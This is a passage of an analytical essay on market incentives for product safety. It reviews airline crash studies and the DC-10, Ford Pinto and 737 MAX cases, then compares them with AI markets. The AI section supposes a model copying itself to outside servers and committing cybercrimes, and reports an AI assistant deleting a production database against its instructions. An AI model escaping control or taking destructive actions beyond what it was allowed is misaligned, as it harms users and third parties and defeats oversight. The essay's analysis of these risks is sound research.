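*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) covers 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell about 1.3 percent on the first day and 1.5 percent over two days. Rose puts the average loss at $12 million in 1990 dollars.

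Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared 34 crashes that were the airline's fault, mainly because of pilot error, with 22 that were not. In the at-fault group, shares fell by about 1.6 percent over one day and 2.3 percent over two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. The falls in the other group were about half as large. Investors may have reacted more strongly when the airline was at fault, but the estimate for the other group is so imprecise that, as Rose notes, the losses could have been the same.

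Airlines usually insure both the aircraft and their liability to passengers almost completely, so the fall in their share price after a crash mostly reflects future costs. Mitchell and Maloney calculated that higher premiums after an at-fault crash cost the airline about $10 million, a third to a half of its loss in value. The other $12 million to $21 million covers lost passengers and everything else. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, wrote that insurers usually set premiums by the record of the whole industry, not of each carrier. Insurers could be using both records, in which case a careless airline's rivals pay part of the cost of its crashes.

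Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large movements in airline shares after accidents. They doubted that these movements gave managers a direct reason to improve safety, because they thought short-term traders caused them. If that is right, even the modest losses in the other studies overstate the penalty for a crash.

### Whether passengers stay away

Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated how many passengers each airline would have carried without its crash. Other researchers compared bookings on particular routes before and after a DC-10 crash. Savage describes similar work by Wong and Yeh on Taiwanese airlines.

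| Crashes | Fall in traffic or bookings | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal American crashes, 1960–77 | Virtually none | – |
| 13 fatal American crashes, 1978–85 | 10–15% of one month's traffic in total | Mostly the first two months |
| Taiwanese crashes, 1981–99 | About 22% a month | Two and a half months |
| DC-10 in Chicago, 1979 | None detectable on 18 routes | Six months before compared with six months after |
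| DC-10 in Sioux City, Iowa, 1989 | One in three passengers avoided DC-10s for two weeks | Within 10% of normal after eight weeks |

The American traffic estimate for 1978 to 1985 is shaky. It implies that the average crash cost the airline more than $100 million in revenue, about eight times the fall in its share value. The two losses should be closer, because an airline saves little when a few more seats are empty. Rose also points out that the airlines that lost the most revenue were not the ones whose shares fell furthest. The estimate rests on only 13 crashes and is barely distinguishable from zero, so share prices are probably the better guide.

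The Taiwanese loss adds up to about 55 percent of a month's traffic, four or five times the American loss. The estimated booking losses could also be too low, because an airline might win passengers back by cutting fares. Savage raises this possibility for the whole literature, but airlines did not seem to lower DC-10 fares after the 1989 crash.

Airlines' willingness to cooperate on safety depends partly on whether a crash at one airline also hurts its rivals. In Taiwan, rivals' traffic fell by about 5 percent for a time after a crash. In the United States, the eight crashes that killed at least 100 people may have raised rivals' traffic by 1 percent for a month, and rivals' share prices did not move. Funari notes, however, that later economists estimated losses at close competitors. A shared loss is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the airlines' behaviour suggests.

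### Aircraft makers and the DC-10

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, examined 19 fatal crashes in which the aircraft itself was under suspicion. The manufacturer's shares fell by about 4 percent over five business days, an average loss of $21.3 million. Chalk argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss and that market forces therefore played a part in air safety.

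Much of the average comes from one crash, the 1979 DC-10 accident, which killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, the plane's manufacturer, lost about 10 percent of its market value, or $100 million, in the first four days. Its shares fell another 10 percent when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the fleet. Chalk's data showed no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed. An earlier study of 46 accidents, which did not separate them by cause, found no effect on manufacturers.

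The grounding makes the DC-10 losses hard to interpret. Investors knew the FAA might order expensive changes to the aircraft, so part of the first fall may also have reflected expected regulation. American Airlines, which had operated the crashed plane, lost about 2 percent at first, too little to distinguish from chance, and 5.3 percent when the DC-10 was grounded. Other airlines that flew DC-10s lost 2.9 percent on the grounding, while airlines without them lost nothing. McDonnell Douglas recovered some of its loss once investigators began to suspect poor maintenance. When another economist, Gordon Karels, repeated the calculation over several periods, the results ranged from a 1 percent gain to a 21 percent loss, none of them statistically significant.

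The 1989 Sioux City crash is a partial check, because the FAA did not ground the DC-10 that time. Early reports blamed the design of the plane's hydraulic system. McDonnell Douglas's shares fell 0.9 percent the next day, when the market fell 0.7 percent, and then rose over the following week. (They had fallen nearly 7 percent on the day of the crash, but the company announced a bad quarter that day and the crash happened after trading closed.) One comparison can't settle the matter, but it suggests that investors worried more about how the regulator would react than about how passengers would.

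But airlines, not passengers, buy aircraft, and they know far more about an aircraft's faults. A manufacturer might fear losing airlines' orders even if no passenger ever checked the type of plane.

### Profit margins and accidents

If passengers rewarded safety as they reward convenient schedules, an airline short of money would have good reason to protect safety. Rose tested whether airlines did so, using data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 5 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 5 percent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 percent lower. William Evans found the same link for all accidents among nearly 100 airlines.

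The connection was clearest among small and medium-sized airlines. At the smallest ones, the same improvement in margins went with 20 percent fewer reported incidents, while the very largest reported more incidents when profits were higher. Rose suggests that large airlines may borrow more easily, attract closer FAA inspection and have better-known safety records. Bad management could both lower profits and cause accidents, so the link does not prove that airlines cut safety spending to save money. But the lower profits came before the accidents, which makes it unlikely that the accidents caused the losses.

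Passengers could learn little from the crash records of airlines that entered the market after Congress ended price control in 1978. Arnold Barnett, the MIT statistician, and Mary Higgins estimated that between 1979 and 1986 a passenger's risk of death per flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one fatal accident each, so passengers had no fatal crashes by which to judge the other 16. Most studies also found that new airlines had no more accidents overall than established ones.

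### What rules and fines did

Commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft to smaller cities, were much more dangerous than the big jet airlines. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training and maintenance, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment for a flight. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because fewer accidents involved equipment failure, pilot error or weather.

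Rose calls the effect of the rules dramatic, but some of the commuters' improvement would probably have come without them. Her review shows that between the same two periods, the larger airlines' accident rate fell by 54 percent and their accidents from equipment failure fell by 71 percent, although the commuter rules did not apply to them. The comparison is imperfect because the commuter figure counts deaths per passenger and the larger airlines' figure counts accidents per flight. The commuters' improvement was also uneven. Moses and Savage report that the commuter accident rate in 1987 was almost double the average of the previous four years.

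The commuter airlines that flew as partners of Allegheny, a larger airline, matched the jet airlines' safety record between 1970 and 1980. Differences in routes and aircraft are unlikely to explain all of this. An airline that sends its customers on to a small partner has a reputation to protect and, unlike its passengers, can inspect the partner's maintenance. This is some of the better evidence that informed buyers can obtain safety, although Rose does not say what Allegheny required of its partners.

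Publicity about fines gave passengers and investors another way to learn about careless airlines. The FAA says it expects bad publicity to deter airlines more than the fines themselves. Funari studied 55 press releases announcing fines between 1998 and 2006. The fines averaged about $389,000, and the largest was $2.5 million. On the day of the announcement, the fined airline's shares did not fall significantly more than other airlines' shares.

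The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 1 percent fall in share price, which at a typical airline would be worth far more than the fine. Across the industry, shares rose slightly on the first day but were down 0.06 to 0.09 percent over two days, which could easily be chance. In a separate study of accident records, Funari found that fines had a negligible effect, while ten more lawsuits in a quarter were followed by 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries. But lawsuits tend to follow bad accidents, and most airlines' injury numbers return to normal after one, so the lawsuits may have prevented fewer injuries than this suggests.

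### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) cites an estimate that Boeing paid $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. Cancelled orders for 1,200 aircraft may have cost it up to $60 billion more. Witting (2020) found that shares of both airlines and aircraft makers reacted negatively to the crashes.

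Most of the $21 billion penalty depended on regulators, though it looks large enough to make any manufacturer careful, at about six times the value of the lives lost if each is valued at $10 million. Airlines, which are expert buyers, kept flying the MAX for more than four months after the first crash. Boeing owed them compensation because governments then grounded the aircraft, in America for twenty months. Some airlines that cancelled orders also needed fewer planes because the pandemic had emptied airports by 2020.

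Passengers paid part of the cost of the MAX grounding. Southwest operated about two-thirds of U.S. MAX flights and had few spare aircraft. Divakaruni and Navarro estimate that its fares rose by 1.7 percent, or about $4, on the routes where it had used the MAX. They treat the grounding as a loss of supply that left the demand for flying unchanged. The rise in fares fits that view, since weaker demand would have made it harder for Southwest to charge more.

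Travel Weekly reported a survey of 2,000 American travellers in which 70 percent said they would hesitate to book a flight on the 737 MAX, 40 percent would pay more to avoid it, and only 14 percent would fly on it within six months of its return. In *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (INFORMS, 2020), Barnett doubted that travellers would act on such answers and predicted that the MAX would soon be flying full. After guards dragged a bleeding passenger off a United flight in 2017, 79 percent of people who knew of the incident said they would choose American over United, but United's traffic and profits rose.

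In a 2020 thesis supervised by Barnett, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, Zhang tested whether early bookings showed travelers avoiding the MAX. Zhang counted occupied seats on the seat maps of two routes, one flown by American and one by Air Canada, for dates before and after the plane's planned return, and found no significant sign of avoidance. The test was weak because buyers of the cheapest tickets could not choose a seat, few people were booking during the pandemic, and many may not have known which flights would use the MAX.

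In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but no one died. Boeing's shares fell by as much as 9 percent, and by early afternoon on the first trading day the company had lost over $9 billion in value, according to Fortune (2024). AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* reports a fifteenfold rise in searches on the travel site Kayak that excluded the model, though presumably from a very small base. Analysts at Bank of America expected Boeing's position as one of only two large manufacturers to protect it.

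Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight events in the first half of that year, seven incidents without deaths and one accident investigators' report. The average abnormal returns were:

| Company | Three trading days | Seven trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer | +2.50% | +3.64% |

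Airbus and Embraer shares rose, which suggests that investors expected some airlines to switch manufacturers, as would happen in a working market. Airline shares as a group did not move significantly, but low-cost airlines and those with mostly Boeing fleets lost value.

The seven-day average exaggerates Boeing's loss. Three of the events happened on March 7, 8 and 11, so their seven-day periods share five trading days and the average counts much of the same fall three times. Cró and colleagues' statistical tests adjust the confidence in the average for overlapping events, but they don't correct its size. The FAA was also auditing Boeing's production at the time and gave the company 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems. As in 1979, investors may have been reacting to what they expected the regulator to do.

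### How the penalties compare with the harm

Borenstein and Zimmerman described the fall in an airline's share value as "quite small relative to the total social cost of the accident". A value of $10 million for a life today is roughly $4 million in 1990 dollars, so the deaths alone in a crash that killed 100 people would be valued at about $400 million. The measured share losses of $12 million to $31 million are 3 to 8 percent of that. If a crash killed 20 people, the deaths would be valued at about $80 million, still more than twice the largest measured loss.

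Insurers also compensated the families, but if they set premiums by the whole industry's record, other airlines paid most of that cost.

Passengers may care about safety even if the penalties for a crash are small. Rose points out that they may learn very little from a crash. They never expected the risk to be zero, and if a crash does not change their estimate of it, they have no reason to switch airlines.

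Suppose a passenger thinks an airline is equally likely to be a careful one that crashes once in 4 million flights or a careless one that crashes once in a million. The airline flies 100,000 times a year and has one crash in five years. The chance that it is careless rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the passenger's estimated risk rises from about 0.63 to 0.80 in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, the extra risk is equivalent to $1.75 a ticket. A well-informed passenger might reasonably accept that for a better departure time. If the airline carried 15 million passengers a year and had to cut every fare by $1.75, it would lose about $26 million a year in revenue. Better-informed passengers would therefore not impose a penalty close to the full loss after a single crash.

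Trust in regulators lowers the penalty further. Passengers have even less reason to avoid an airline after a crash if they believe that the FAA keeps every airline reasonably safe and that investigators will find and fix the cause. Barnett expected people to return to the MAX because aviation experts around the world were examining it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, passengers could fear a repeat at any time, and U.S. airlines carried 19 percent fewer people that November than a year earlier.

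Bookings could also respond little to crashes because passengers are uninformed. Half the people in a Bank of America survey in December 2019 had not heard of the MAX controversy, and some booking sites hid the aircraft type behind an extra click. But the passengers who avoided DC-10s in 1989 clearly knew which aircraft they were booking. Most were back within eight weeks, more than a year before investigators published their findings, so they were not waiting for proof that the aircraft was safe. They may have trusted the authorities to deal with the problem or stopped thinking about it.

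Rose also considered the possibility that the threat of losing customers works so well that airlines rarely risk it. Economists would then see few severe penalties because few airlines had earned one. Share prices and bookings cannot distinguish this explanation from trust or ignorance, because every airline in the American studies operated under federal safety rules. No one has measured how passengers would treat an airline that nobody inspected.

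## Case reports: hazards that manufacturers knew about

Official inquiries and lawsuits give access to a company's internal files, so they can show what its staff knew before a crash and why they did not act, which share prices and bookings do not show. The records are unusually full for three American products. The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 could come off in flight, the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto could leak when another car hit it from behind, and software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down while the pilots pulled it up.

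### The DC-10 cargo door

The DC-10's cargo door opened outward, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. A ground worker locked the door by pulling down a handle, which also shut a small vent door. The vent was supposed to stay open if the latches had not caught, so that the cabin could not hold pressure. But a worker who pulled hard enough could bend a rod and shut the vent even when the latches had not caught, so the door looked locked.

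Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970 and that the FAA told McDonnell Douglas to correct the problem. On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The pilots steered by varying engine thrust and landed with all 67 people alive.

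In less than four weeks, the NTSB sent the FAA *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), which proposed a lock that would close only if the locking pins were in place, and a way to protect the floor if a hold lost pressure.

The FAA can require owners to repair an aircraft by issuing an airworthiness directive. It drafted one for the DC-10's cargo door but never released it. Instead, it accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to send the airlines service bulletins, which are a manufacturer's own repair instructions. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* says that John Shaffer, the FAA's administrator, and Jackson McGowen, who ran the company's aircraft division, made this "gentleman's agreement". Shaffer later said that a bulletin worked as well as a directive. The company never explained its preference, but Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* suggests that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for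 a new aircraft. Three manufacturers were selling wide-body jets at the time, and many people in the industry doubted that the market could support all three. Fear of losing customers, which is supposed to make a company fix hazards, may also have given McDonnell Douglas a reason to keep this one quiet.

Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that had built the DC-10's fuselage and doors. Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, he wrote that cargo doors would inevitably come open during the next twenty years and that he expected this to "usually result in the loss of the airplane". According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, Applegate also feared that McDonnell Douglas was preparing to let Convair take the blame. His superior, J. B. Hurt, did not dispute the danger but warned that if Convair raised it, McDonnell Douglas might make Convair pay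 for the repairs, and Convair did not pass Applegate's warning on.

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London, full of passengers stranded by a British Airways strike. Its rear cargo door came off at about 11,000 feet. The floor carried more weight than that of the DC-10 at Windsor, and its collapse cut the cables that controlled the tail. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

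One of the 1972 bulletins called for a support plate that stopped anyone from forcing the handle down. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that it had fitted the plate to this aircraft before delivery, but investigators found that it had not. Four days after the crash, the FAA made the bulletins compulsory. The amended order, the FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975), cites one bulletin dated June 19, 1972, a week after the Windsor accident. The French commission of inquiry recommended that authorities use binding orders whenever safety is at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

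The FAA has since questioned whether a binding order in 1972 would have prevented the crash, because the false records would have shown that the aircraft complied. That is a fair point about the plate, but not about the floor, which the NTSB had also asked the FAA to address. A floor that could survive a sudden loss of pressure would have protected the passengers even with a badly closed door. The FAA required changes to the floors of all wide-body jets in 1975. It did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989, after a door opened on a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers died. Boeing and the FAA had known since 1987 of a similar incident on a Pan Am 747.

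### The Ford Pinto and its memo

In 1970 Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car meant to weigh less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, and a collision from behind could drive the tank forward onto bolts that punctured it. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld damages for Richard Grimshaw, who was severely burned in a Pinto at 13. According to the court, Ford's prototypes had leaked fuel in tests at 21 miles per hour, and changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. This evidence suggests that Ford knew about the hazard and could have fixed it cheaply, though much of it came from a former Ford engineer who testified against the company, and an appeal court has to read the evidence in favour of the jury's verdict.

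The public learned a more dramatic version. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of delaying improvements for eight years because an internal analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, had found them unprofitable. The magazine printed the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

| Losses avoided | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
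| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |

Against these benefits, Ford's analysts set the cost of an $11 change to 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and even the heading that Mother Jones reprinted refers to a rollover test. It counted 12.5 million vehicles because it covered the cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in the United States. Ford wrote it in 1973 to persuade NHTSA not to adopt a stricter rule, and took the value of a life from NHTSA's own figures. The memo counted losses to society as a whole, whereas a company weighing repairs against lawsuits would have counted only the compensation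 it expected to pay on its own vehicles.

The memo shows how a regulator and a manufacturer valued safety at the time. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, a book chapter on the case, traces cost-benefit analysis at Ford to Robert McNamara, who had championed the company's 1956 safety campaign. With Ford's other figures unchanged, the $11 repair would have broken even if a life were valued at about $690,000. A value of $10 million today is about $1.4 million in 1973 dollars, so the same calculation would now favour the repair by a wide margin. The original calculation went against the repair largely because NHTSA's value for a life was low, though Ford's estimates of deaths and costs mattered too.

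Schwartz also compared the car's record with those of other cars. In 1975 and 1976 the Pinto made up 1.9 percent of cars on American roads and was involved in 1.9 percent of fatal accidents with a fire. Its overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, but its record in rear-impact fires was worse. Mother Jones had estimated at least 500 unnecessary burn deaths, while NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-impact fires.

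These corrections clear the memo of the worst charge, but Ford still made its choice about the tank. The company changed the tank's protection on new Pintos when a federal rear-impact standard took effect for 1977 models. In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. NHTSA announced in May that it had found a safety defect, and in June Ford recalled 1.5 million older cars to fit a plastic shield and a better filler pipe. The recall followed a magazine exposé, a verdict and a federal finding, so nobody can say which of them would have been enough on its own.

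Indiana then prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto that August. Richard Epstein, a law professor writing at the time, wrote that steady bad publicity inflamed local feeling. The court moved the trial to another town, and the jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

### How the 737 MAX came to depend on one sensor

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, promising that its new engines would improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing launched a re-engined 737 in August 2011. An industry analyst estimated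 the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month inquiry in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its conclusions are harsh, but they rest largely on Boeing's own emails and test records.

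The larger engines did not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. That made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. Two sensors on the outside of the fuselage measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, but MCAS used the reading of only one. If that reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

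Airlines wanted pilots to switch from the older 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would have to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the clause could cost Boeing $391 million if Southwest bought them all. This gave Boeing a direct financial incentive to persuade the FAA to require less training. The airlines' wish was not careless in itself, since similar cockpits and procedures can make flying safer for pilots who switch between versions of an aircraft. The harm came from what Boeing left out to meet it.

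In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond in four seconds. The following year Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Managers also turned down an engineer's request for a display of computed airspeed that pilots could check against the measured speed, partly because it might lead to simulator training.

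In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In March 2016 it gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, although the officials who approved it did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had struggled with it.

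### The warning light and the company's inspectors

The Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to have a standard alert that told pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for a separate display of the sensor readings, so it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

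The FAA had not required the alert for safety, although Boeing had to provide it once it was part of the approved design. The episode still matters for the idea that airlines get the safety they pay for, because an airline that declined the optional display knew it was giving up a readout but not that it was also giving up the alert.

Federal law let the FAA authorise Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. At least four of the authorised employees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing was not obliged to share the result. Delegation relies on the manufacturer's expertise, as NTSB investigations do, but it also relies on employees to report bad news to the regulator without going through their own managers.

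### Two crashes, and what followed by 2026

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the tail control, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next crew counteracted MCAS, an automatic flight-control system that their manual did not describe, more than twenty times before the crash.

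The FAA estimated that December that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The forecast covered decades of flying by a growing fleet, so the risk over the next few months was much smaller than the total suggests. But on March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the pilots' actions. Ethiopian Airlines and a few others stopped flying the MAX on their own, and China, the European Union and Canada grounded it before the FAA did on March 13.

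When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and pilots to train in a simulator. Congress passed a law that December requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems such as MCAS. The law also set a deadline after which new aircraft would need a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The FAA had exempted the MAX from this requirement. In 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for the remaining MAX versions and asked for other improvements instead.

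Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Prosecutors revived the case against Boeing after the 2024 panel blowout, then asked to drop it. Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge granted the request but made clear that he disagreed with it.

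Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court in August 2026. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a federal jury awarded $29 million that month to the family of a UN engineer who died in the crash. The award is nearly three times the $10 million that economists might assign to a life, so liability can exceed the harm. It came more than seven years after the crash.

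Shareholders who sued over the blowout have done worse. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that in July they lost the right to sue as a group. In August a Delaware court dismissed a suit that tried to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

### What expert customers asked for

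Pinto buyers had no practical way to judge a fuel tank. Airlines should be the customers most able to make a manufacturer careful, because they employ engineers and pilots and buy from the same few manufacturers for decades. American's threat to buy from Airbus changed Boeing's plans within months, but American was asking for lower fuel costs. Southwest's contract gave Boeing a financial incentive to avoid training but no incentive for a second sensor.

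In 2017 some foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator training for the MAX, which went beyond the required minimum, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one out of it. He later boasted to a colleague about the money he was saving the company. Those airlines had the expertise to want more training, and they would have insisted on it if Boeing had told them about MCAS.

The size of the eventual penalty does not explain Boeing's choice either. The $391 million at stake in Southwest's contract is about 2 percent of the $21 billion that the crashes are thought to have cost Boeing. If all 3,600 aircraft on order at certification had carried the same discount, the total would have been $3.6 billion, or 17 percent. In that case, accepting simulator training would have made financial sense if it removed a risk of disaster greater than 17 percent. A large penalty can deter only people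 who see the risk, and nobody at Boeing seems to have made this comparison. The engineer who approved the redesign did not know the facts he would have needed to make it.

Regulators failed in both aviation cases. The FAA decided against a binding order on the DC-10 at the manufacturer's request, and it certified the MAX without understanding MCAS. In the Pinto's case, NHTSA took from 1969 to 1976 to bring a rear-impact rule into effect, but it did eventually force changes. The FAA's failures do not show that the market would have done better alone. McDonnell Douglas had its own bulletins for almost two years before the Paris crash. The FAA could have made them compulsory at any point in that time, but it did so only after the crash, within four days.

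### Hazards that never reached an inquiry

Inquiries follow disasters, so case reports leave out the hazards that manufacturers fixed in time. Suppose manufacturers learn of 1,000 serious hazards in a decade, promptly fix 950 and neglect 50, five of which lead to disasters. Investigators would study those five and find in each that the company knew of the hazard and delayed. If manufacturers had neglected 500 hazards, there would be more reports, but the typical one would read the same. A reader who sees only the reports cannot tell a careful industry with a few lapses from a careless one.

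Even in these cases, some companies fixed problems quietly. Many airlines voluntarily followed the DC-10 bulletins and retrained the workers who closed the doors. The Paris inquiry mentions those airlines only as background.

Investigators also collect warnings after they know the outcome. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to a senior manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He was worried about rushed work on the assembly line, but the main fault behind both crashes was in the design of MCAS. Large engineering projects produce many such messages, and most are not followed by a disaster. To judge whether Boeing ignored warnings more often than a careful company would, investigators would need to know how many warnings it received, how many it acted on and how many proved unfounded.

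A single case refutes the claim that a manufacturer with expert customers and a great deal to lose will always fix a hazard it knows about. To learn how often manufacturers do fix them, a researcher would have to start from hazards instead of crashes, for example by taking every service bulletin issued in one year and recording who followed it, how soon, and whether a regulator had to step in. The DC-10 door would be one entry in a long list of hazards, most of which newspapers never covered.

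## Comparison: which market conditions carry over to AI

Airlines employ engineers, yet they could not see that a flight-control system on the 737 MAX relied on one sensor. Most customers of AI developers know less about the product than airlines do, but they find many of its faults much sooner. A user soon notices that a chatbot invents facts, for example, but might rely for years on an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as editing files or making payments, without learning that it could delete a company's records.

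Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts AI accidents by how often they happen, how much harm they do and whether the victims are the developer's customers. A user who takes slightly wrong advice from a chatbot suffers a frequent, minor accident. A model that copied itself to outside servers during testing and committed major cybercrimes would cause a rare, severe one, and its victims might never have bought anything from the developer. Trout expects competing developers to work on reducing bad advice, because that wins customers, but to neglect preventing the escape. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory insurance against the rare disasters, which gives Trout a professional interest in this conclusion, but the car and aircraft evidence supports much of it.

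### What buyers can see before they pay

Customers can judge frequent AI failures more easily than most car or aircraft hazards. A travel agency can try out a customer-service chatbot for a week and count the wrong answers, but a car buyer cannot test crashworthiness that way. Customers also care about these failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

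Competition has been slower to fix these failures than that would suggest. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each, and also tested them with reworded instructions and simulated technical faults. Accuracy rose quickly over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, and models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Customers kept buying, partly because a programmer who reviews an assistant's code can catch its mistakes. Newer models did judge their own accuracy better and break rules less often. The study used only two sets of tasks.

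Severe failures are much harder to find in a trial. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against its instructions, and a customer who had tried it for a month might have seen only useful work. Even the researchers' tests are too small to find rare failures reliably, with five attempts at each of 26 customer-service tasks, or 130 in total. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 attempts, a test of that size has an 88 percent chance of missing it.

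Aircraft makers cannot verify by flying that they meet the FAA's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Instead, their engineers show from the design that several independent parts would have to fail together. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how often a language model will do something disastrous. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that human error has moved from the driver to the people who write the software, and that it can stay hidden until the system meets an unusual situation.

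Many AI customers are companies that buy repeatedly and employ specialists, as airlines do. A bank can run a model on 10,000 invoices its staff have already processed and compare the results. But it would struggle to find the one oddly worded invoice that makes an agent with access to its accounts pay a thief. Trout thinks business customers may understand their risks less well than ordinary users, because a system used throughout a company's operations can have effects nobody foresaw.

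Freight shippers could judge a carrier's care from small damage claims, but AI customers can't yet rely on small errors to predict large ones. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones but did worse on safety, so a customer who chose a model for its consistency might have chosen one that broke more rules.

### Tracing a failure to its maker

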